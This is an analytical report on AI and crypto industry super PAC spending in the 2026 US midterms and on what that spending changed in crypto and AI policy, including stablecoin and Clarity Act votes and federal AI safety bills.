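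Published figures for the Graham race range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. White's race-by-race results, from 4 November, give "nearly $4.1 million" for her primary runoff and the general election together. Five days earlier, Rouhandeh (2026) put the sum at $4.5 million in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, using the third-quarter filings. Sataua's figure of $4,801,981 is the highest, although it comes from White's own tracker. Late filings can't account for the whole gap, since the lowest figure is newer than the middle one.

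The totals more likely differ because they cover different committees. Sataua adds up spending by two of the network's super PACs, American Mission and Building the Future. If White's $4.1 million covers American Mission alone, Building the Future spent the other $0.7 million. By any of the three counts, the network spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general election.

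### The crypto races

Crypto super PACs spent $170.5 million across 100 seats, up from about $133 million across 67 seats in 2024. More than a third of the 2026 money went to Ohio, where they spent $40 million supporting the Republican senator Jon Husted and $24 million opposing Brown (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). This was the most the industry had ever spent on one race. Fairshake had claimed credit for Brown's defeat in 2024, but he won this time.

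Fairshake also lost two allies in the House. Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the subcommittee that handles digital assets, lost after crypto groups spent $1.9 million to keep him in office. Bill Huizenga of Michigan lost a race that was still too close to call the morning after the election. Other crypto committees backed losing Republicans in Senate races in Texas ($1.4 million), Michigan ($810,000) and Iowa ($700,000).

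The exception was Nebraska, where Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against Osborn. Ricketts kept his seat by 6.6 points in a harder contest than expected. White notes that Osborn had also spoken well of crypto, so Fairshake was protecting an established ally rather than stopping an opponent of the industry.

Crypto did better in the primaries. Its super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that supported the winning side. Andy Barr, for instance, won the Republican Senate nomination in Kentucky with nearly $8 million of their help, and then won the seat. Democrats Christian Menefee in Texas, Adrian Boafo in Maryland and Jasmine Clark in Georgia also won.

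Most of the failures were efforts to defeat a candidate. Fairshake and its allies spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Democratic primary for an Illinois Senate seat, but she won by nearly eight points. They also spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in Illinois and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in Florida, and failed to stop either. All three candidates won again in November. AI and crypto groups together spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois primaries and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026), an Associated Press report.

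The general-election losses owe a good deal to Fairshake's decision to cut back its support for Democrats in close races, just before a year in which Democrats won nearly everywhere. In 2024 it spent about $10 million each on two Democrats in close Senate races, and both won. In 2026 no crypto group spent more than about $1 million to help any Democrat in a general election, and the Democrats who got that much held safe or fairly safe seats. According to Grigera Naón's figures, Fairshake and its affiliates spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats, some of it in primaries. The remaining $13.5 million of Fairshake's $154.5 million matches what it spent against Osborn.

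### Six scores for one record

The 92% figure comes from a Fairshake spokesman, who told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White split the races by how competitive they were, and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 that were in real doubt. That makes 84 wins in 92 races, or 91%, which is close to Fairshake's own figure.

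In the tracker's *Election results*, White counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, which publishes race forecasts, rates it a toss-up or leaning to one party. For primaries, White relies on polling. White counts money as successful if the candidate it supported won or the candidate it opposed lost.

The table scores Fairshake's record in six ways. The last row compares the $13.5 million for Nebraska with the $58.6 million that White reports for the Husted, Huizenga and Steil races.

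| What is counted | Successful | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All races, by Fairshake's count | 86 of 93 | 92% |
| Races with a favoured candidate | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive races, primaries included | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Competitive general elections | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| All dollars | About half of $154.5m | About 50% |
| Dollars in competitive general elections | $13.5m of $72.1m | 19% |

Counting races won and lost gives a small donation to a sure winner the same weight as the whole Ohio campaign. This cycle, crypto groups spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats, or $3.9 million in all. If those candidates all won, the count would be 26 wins for $3.9 million and one loss for the $64 million spent in Ohio.

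As in 2024, safe races alone explain most of the score. If each of the 74 favourites had a 95% chance of winning without help, and each of the other 18 candidates had an even chance, Fairshake could have expected about 79 wins in 92 races, or 86%. If the favourites' chances were 98%, it could have expected 89%. Its 91% on White's count is only a few wins better, and most of those extra wins came from the safest races. It won ten of the 18 competitive races, one more than expected at even chances.

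Counting by dollar corrects for the small gifts but makes the score depend heavily on the Ohio race. Fairshake's own share of the money spent there was probably about $55 million, and other crypto committees supplied the rest. If Husted had won, Fairshake's success rate by dollar would have risen from about 50% to around 85%, with every other result unchanged. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how Fairshake did in the other 90-odd races.

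Measuring by dollars also makes a network that avoids hard races look better. Leading the Future's known losses are Graham, Flint, Buckhout and, in the Illinois primary, Jesse Jackson Jr. It spent about $7.3 million on them, a fifth of its $37.6 million for the cycle. It may have had other losses, but on these figures it did much better by dollar than Fairshake. Its largest successful spending was the $8.2 million against Bores, which counts as a success under White's rule even though the winner had co-sponsored the same AI law.

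Buckhout's race is hard to score for a related reason. Leading the Future spent money on her primary, which she won, but Davis beat her in November. White's tracker handles such cases by scoring primary money separately. In the primaries for 88 of the seats on the November ballot, crypto and AI groups met their goal in 80, or 91%, but only 72% of their primary money went to the winning side, so again they did worse in the races where they spent more.

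Counting only competitive races comes closest to measuring what the money did, because an advertisement can change the result only where it is in doubt. But this method can understate the donors' effect. If early spending turns a close race into a comfortable one, late ratings will list it as safe, and the sample will leave out the donors' most effective spending. The sample is also so small that one more win would have raised Fairshake's record in competitive general elections from 25% to 50%.

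All six scores are based only on who won, so they don't measure what the money changed. Fairshake may have cut Brown's margin in Ohio by several points and still lost, and Ricketts might have won without its help.

### Data centres at the polls

Well before the vote, Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 76% of voters in NBC News' election-day exit poll opposed a new one in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports large majorities against data centres.

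Communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 40 of the votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Ohio held 21 of the votes. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). One of the five was Piqua, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre. Its voters also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project. A Wisconsin community voted to require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

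Some accounts give the score as 46 of 47. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, counts six measures that communities decided earlier in the year, so the two scores agree if all six went against data centres.

These results are very lopsided, but they aren't a national sample. Places tend to hold such votes when a project is planned nearby or residents have organised against one. Ohio and Illinois supplied 28 of the 41 measures, and some of the Illinois questions were only advisory. The measures are good evidence of what people want near their homes, but weaker evidence of how they chose a senator, since a Republican can vote to keep Meta out of town and still vote for Husted.

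The exit poll asked about that choice more directly, and 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) described this kind of answer as a majority for whom data centres were "a top issue". That is a stronger claim, because a voter can name half a dozen major factors. People also tend to agree that an issue matters when a pollster asks about it by name. When a survey earlier in the year had people weigh AI against other subjects, AI ranked 29th of 39. Feelings about data centres may have hardened by November, but some of the difference surely comes from how the question was asked.

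### Four explanations for the losses

A national swing to the Democrats could explain most of the results. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists reasons to expect one: the cost of groceries, housing and health care, the war in Iran and its effect on fuel prices, and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. If the swing was the main cause, Republicans should have lost close races whoever paid for their advertisements, and Democrats with industry money should have won theirs. That is nearly what happened. Democrats won all six of the AI races in the table above in which they had a candidate, whichever network opposed them. The nine losing candidates on White's election-night list were all Republicans beaten by Democrats. But as Garofalo says, few people had predicted the size of the swing, so something must have added to the ordinary causes.

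Anger about data centres could be that something. If so, the pattern should be narrower, with candidates whom voters connect with data centres doing worse than other Republicans, most of all near planned sites. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and Brown called Husted "the face of data centers". The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard-line positions against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

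The results are hard to interpret because party and position on data centres overlap. Newsweek scored every member of Congress on the issue from one (sceptic) to five (booster), and Rouhandeh gives averages of 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. A vote against a supporter of data centres was therefore usually a vote against a Republican. The Texas result doesn't separate the two either. Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium on data centres and beat Governor Greg Abbott, but in September Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for them.

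Several commentators prefer a third explanation, that voters turned against the industry's money and the people behind it. Koebler (2026), in *'There Is One Fight'*, called the election "a wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview". On this view, support from a technology super PAC should lose a candidate votes, in either party and for crypto as well as AI. Moskowitz won with Leading the Future's help, and so did all 74 of Fairshake's favourites. These victories count against the explanation but don't rule it out, because a favourite can lose several points to a backlash and still win easily. Voters also have to know about the money before they can resent it, and most of the advertisements mentioned neither AI nor crypto. The explanation is most plausible in South Carolina, where Andrews made an issue of Graham's AI support.

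The super PACs may also have picked poor candidates. Graham had needed a runoff to win her own party's nomination, and Buckhout had already lost to Davis in 2024. If the candidates were the main problem, they should have run behind other Republicans in the same states. In Ohio the Republicans also lost the governorship, so Husted wasn't the only Republican who struggled there. But he faced an unusually strong opponent, since Brown had run far ahead of his party's presidential candidate in the state two years before.

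All four explanations apply in Ohio: a swing to the Democrats, 21 local votes on data centres, record spending by an unpopular industry and a formidable challenger. Any of them would lead us to expect a Brown win, so his victory isn't evidence for one over the others.

### Attempts to isolate a cause

The most direct attempt looks at counties rather than candidates. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) describes an analysis by the group Humans First, which found that Republican counties with data-centre projects had moved away from the party. This fits the data-centre explanation, but Republicans lost ground across the country, so a swing in these counties would be expected anyway. A more useful measure is how much further they swung than similar Republican counties without a project. Even that comparison could mislead, because companies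 choose sites for their land, power and transport, and counties that have those may be changing politically for other reasons.

A Hart Research exit poll in battleground areas gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). That advantage does not mean the issue won them votes, because people who have just voted for a Democrat will often say they prefer Democrats on whatever they are asked about. The poll was also commissioned by Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group that campaigns on energy and has an interest in the result.

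*Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) examines only New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, where a Democrat won unexpectedly. One district can show how a local dispute enters a campaign, but not whether the Democrat would have won without it, in a year when Democrats also won unexpectedly in South Carolina and Kansas.

None of these attempts tests the effect of the super PACs' money. A researcher could do so by comparing candidates of the same party, with and without industry backing, in districts with similar past votes, and checking separately for nearby data-centre projects. Precinct returns would help show whether any penalty was larger closer to the sites. But the super PACs chose their candidates partly for their chances of winning, so backed and unbacked candidates would differ from the start. There would also be very few cases, because White's tracker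 lists only 16 competitive general elections with crypto or AI money.

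## What the giving has changed in policy

By December 2026, Andreessen Horowitz had gotten much of what it wanted from President Trump and far less from Congress, although its super PACs spent mainly on congressional races. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, and Trump had signed a law on stablecoins and an order opposing state AI laws. Congress had not passed the larger crypto bill the industry wanted, or any law overriding state AI rules.

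### The Coinbase lawsuit

The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, one of the firm's best-known investments, on 27 February 2025, five weeks after Trump took office. Engadget counts the decision among the signs that the firm's spending is "paying off", but cautions that donations alone don't explain it.

If the firm's money made a difference, it probably did so by helping Trump win, because Congress does not decide which lawsuits the SEC brings. Any such effect is hard to detect. Andreessen is known to have given about $5.3 million to Trump's side in 2024, in a presidential race that cost billions. Trump's campaign had started taking crypto donations in May 2024, two months before the firm's founders endorsed him. Only one gift to his super PAC, MAGA Inc., has a known date, and it came in spring 2025, after the SEC had dropped the case.

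The SEC also changed its approach to the whole crypto industry. A month later it dropped its case against Kraken, another exchange. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes the agency's policy as radically different under Trump, who chose Paul Atkins, a former adviser to the industry, to lead it. In *Move Fast and Break Everything*, Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026) point to a motive unrelated to campaign gifts. Trump and his family invested heavily in crypto and profited as the rules loosened. They also write that crypto billionaires and companies had turned Trump from a sceptic into a champion early in the 2024 campaign. Andreessen Horowitz was part of that industry but began supporting Trump fairly late.

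### The stablecoin law

On 18 July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar). It was the first federal law on any type of digital asset, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reflections on "Crypto Week" and What Comes Next*. Fortune (2025) credited the law, along with the shake-up at the SEC, to the more than $200 million the crypto industry had spent on elections.

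The Senate vote suggests that the bill's passage did not depend on winning races. In May 2025 the bill passed its main test by 66–32, six votes more than it needed. If its opponents had won all four of the Senate races on which the crypto super PACs spent most in 2024, it would still have had at least 62 votes. The Washington Examiner's *Crypto builds 2026 war chest to protect foothold in Congress* reports that 16 Democrats voted for it, including Adam Schiff, who had won the California primary in which Fairshake attacked Katie Porter.

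The money could still have changed how sitting members voted. Ferguson and colleagues tested this on 212 House Democrats, 102 of whom voted for the GENIUS Act. For each member, they added up direct gifts from crypto donors and crypto spending supporting the member since the 2022 cycle, then subtracted crypto spending against the member. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Besides the money, they included two measures of ideology and the shares of rich households and Hispanic residents in the district.

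Each extra $1,000 received was associated with 0.2% higher odds of a yes vote. For a Democrat with the average 48% chance of voting yes, $10,000 would add about half a percentage point, and $100,000 would raise the chance to about 53%. More than half of House Democrats had received less than $10,000, and about a fifth had received $100,000 or more. On the Clarity Act, the larger crypto bill that the House passed the same week, the estimated effect was half as large and just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

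These estimates probably overstate the effect of the money. Donors prefer members who already agree with them, and a general measure of ideology doesn't capture what a member thinks of crypto. The count also runs to the end of July 2025, about two weeks after the House vote, so it may include rewards for a yes vote. Ferguson advises the industry critic Better Markets, though the method and the data are public.

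Even if the result is correct, the effect is too small to explain why the law passed. The model predicts that $300,000 raises the chance of a yes vote by roughly 15 percentage points. If crypto money had that effect on each of the 40 or so most heavily funded Democrats, it would have added about six votes for a bill that passed the House 308–122.

An earlier study by the same group has a better design. It tracked whether Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 later voted to weaken the law. Each additional $100,000 from the financial industry raised the odds that they would by 13.9%. Because these members had all voted for the law, differences in their original views are less likely to explain the result, although donors may still have known who was wavering.

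### The crypto bill that stalled

The industry cared more about the Clarity Act, which would give the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) most of the oversight of crypto and leave the rest to the SEC. The House passed it in July 2025 with 78 Democratic votes, more than twice as many as expected. Ryan VanGrack, vice chair of Coinbase, told NPR that the bill was the best chance yet to regulate a market in which tens of millions of Americans invest. Opponents thought its safeguards were too weak.

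In January 2026 Tim Scott, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, postponed work on the bill indefinitely, hours after Coinbase's chief executive came out against the current draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto industry spent tens of millions influencing now-delayed cryptocurrency regulations*. Coinbase executives had given Scott's campaign $21,000 the previous September. The donations are weak evidence that Coinbase bought the delay, because a bill meant to please the industry is in trouble once its largest American exchange rejects it, regardless of who has given to the chairman.

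Later that month the Senate Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC, began amending its own version of the bill. The day before, Fairshake announced that it had $193 million for the midterms. FinTech Weekly reports that $74 million of this had arrived since the previous July, and that Andreessen Horowitz had supplied about a third of that.

The Senate voted on 15 September, seven weeks before the election, on whether to take up the bill. The motion needed 60 votes but failed 49–50, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). A few Republicans joined the Democrats in opposing it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Cynthia Lummis, a Republican who leads the subcommittee on digital assets, accused Democrats of rejecting protections for customers' money.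 The bill was still pending in late October but will expire if it isn't enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

This defeat is the best evidence that the campaign could not simply buy votes. In 2025, 16 Senate Democrats helped advance the stablecoin bill. By September 2026, Fairshake had far more money and could still have spent it against members who were about to face voters, but Democrats blocked the bill its donors wanted most.

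### The order against state AI laws

In December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order against them. He told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States that kept the listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. But the president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

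Johnston writes that the firm "successfully pushed for" the order. The firm wanted something like it and had good access to the White House. But several other companies were also asking for preemption, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was a technology investor who needed little persuading. Leading the Future is unlikely to have caused the order, since it had barely begun spending on races and had already irritated the White House by October.

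The order did not stop states from regulating AI, and New York's RAISE Act became law later the same month. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025, about as many as in 2024. By June 2026, three state laws applied specifically to developers of the most powerful models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

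### Former partners and a seat on the council

Johnston also notes that former partners of the firm took important government posts. In December 2024 Trump chose Sriram Krishnan as a White House adviser on AI. He also picked Scott Kupor, the firm's longtime managing partner, to run the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal workforce. Krishnan's job gave him a direct part in AI policy, while Kupor's had little to do with it.

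Marc Andreessen joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in March 2026. The council gives advice and cannot make rules. A seat adds to a donor's standing in Washington, but Andreessen was a famous investor who had endorsed the president, so he would have been a plausible choice even without the donations.

Appointments are generally poor evidence of the power of donations, because presidents choose people who share their views, and such people are also likely to give them money. One failed nomination is more informative, because it shows that even with a friendly president, the firm could lose when another donor wanted something different. In early 2025 Trump nominated Brian Quintenz, the firm's head of crypto policy, to chair the CFTC, the agency that would have gained most from the Clarity Act. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, also large crypto donors, objected,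 and the White House withdrew the nomination that autumn. Michael Selig now has the job.

### Federal preemption in December 2026

The firm's main aim in AI policy looked more achievable in the summer of 2026 than it does now. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they turned part of it into a bill requiring independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

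The bills then became stricter, and the leading ones dropped preemption. The table's information on the September draft comes from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and its information on the last three comes from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Main rules for developers | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft, June | Federal oversight and testing | Some blocked for three years |
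| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Duty of care; government can block unsafe models | Overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Outside evaluation and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act, from Schiff | Approval needed before release | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability for harm to third parties | Stronger laws survive |

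None of these is law. The last three would set minimum federal standards that states could exceed. They would also regulate how companies develop AI, which the firm has opposed since its fight against SB 1047. The SAFE AI Act could let officials limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

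Hashim and colleagues call the disappearance of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Preemption disappeared partly because of who wrote the bills. Obernolte, who led the House campaign for preemption, has not signed on to Trahan's new version. Trump can also veto any bill, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

Policy was also responding to the technology, so the firm's losses don't prove that its money had no effect. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the administration had mostly dismissed AI's national security risks and tried to preempt state safety laws, but officials changed course after the announcement. By December the administration was already effectively deciding which advanced models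 could be released, and Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's licensing bill as a formal version of that practice. The White House, where the firm had the most influence, had therefore moved away from the firm's position before the election.

Trump also relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September AI companies signed an accord with him on safety, and on 3 December the White House gave six of them until the end of the year to hire outside auditors. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A voluntary accord does not change state laws. It might still help the firm's case if companies can argue that they already have national standards, but it adds safety duties that the firm's roadmap left out.

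The firm's opponents also write bills that suit them. In October Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Influence without winning races

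Donors can gain influence even when their candidates lose or would have won anyway. Of the ways they do so, access has the clearest experimental support. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. All the people who wanted to attend were donors, but the group told only a randomly chosen set of offices that they were. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others. Because the offices were chosen at random, the difference can't be explained by donors giving to politicians who already favor them. The experiment measured meetings, which may not change votes.

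The firm's founders have paid for this kind of access. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12,000 to French Hill, whose House committee handles most crypto bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill*. Hill had received a total of $180,500 from the crypto sector. But the gifts may have added little, since Hill already favoured the industry's bills and the firm was influential enough that White House officials called it for advice.

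Donations could also influence lawmakers through fear. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) writes that one aim of the AI super PACs is to punish lawmakers who push state rules. In Chamon and Kaplan's model in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), an interest group can threaten to fund a politician's opponent. If the politician gives in, the group never has to spend the money, so its visible donations understate its power. The model predicts that such groups will give mostly to candidates who are almost certain to win, and Chamon and Kaplan found this pattern in donations to House races from 1984 to 1990.

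Fairshake's spending fits that prediction, since four-fifths of its races in 2026 had a clear or likely favourite. It also fits simpler explanations, such as buying goodwill or improving a win rate. A legislator who drops a bill out of fear has no reason to say so, which makes the effect very hard to measure. The Clarity Act vote suggests the effect has limits. White argues that the midterm losses have reduced it further, because much of the super PACs' leverage came from lawmakers' belief that the groups usually win.

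Schiff's record suggests that political spending also has limited influence on the politicians it helps. He benefited from the crypto industry's $10 million in attacks on Porter and later voted for the stablecoin bill, but his AI bill would require government approval for new models. He was already friendly to crypto before the attacks began, so they may not have affected even his stablecoin vote.

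The firm spent $1.49 million on lobbying in Washington, far less than it donated, but the lobbying may still pay off. The best comparison is Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), which covers energy bills in the 2007–08 Congress. Kang estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a provision became law, but that the average return was more than 130% because the laws were worth so much to the companies. The same could easily be true of a firm that manages over $90 billion.

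Lobbyists can also influence policy after a law passes, when few voters are paying attention and there is no need to win an election. The GENIUS Act appeared to ban interest on stablecoins, which helped persuade banks not to fight it. Ferguson and colleagues report that by January 2026 a large issuer was advertising returns of 10% through affiliated companies, and both banks and crypto firms were asking regulators and Congress to intervene.

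### The donors after November

Some donors had lost faith in the campaign before the vote. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already stopped giving to Leading the Future. In early December the two men called for standards to keep people "in control of the future", though they may still prefer light ones.

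Sledge reported in late October that the super PACs were also changing tactics in response to opposition from both parties. A week after the vote, The Washington Post reported that some technology leaders were "plotting a dramatic shift in strategy", as quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026). This could mean giving more to Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, or relying more on lobbying. Gazetteer SF's *Losing cope* (2026) collected the first public reactions, which were mostly jokes and complaints. Elon Musk joked about the failure of his "election-interfering lasers".

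Andreessen Horowitz announced its next gift to Fairshake the day before the 2024 election, but no comparable pledge for 2028 had surfaced by early December 2026. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, which is enough to start again but less than either of its founding donors at the firm gave it. But in an analysis of the next presidential race summarised by Hashim and colleagues, Irwin expects AI spending in 2028 to far exceed what the industry and its opponents spent in the midterms.
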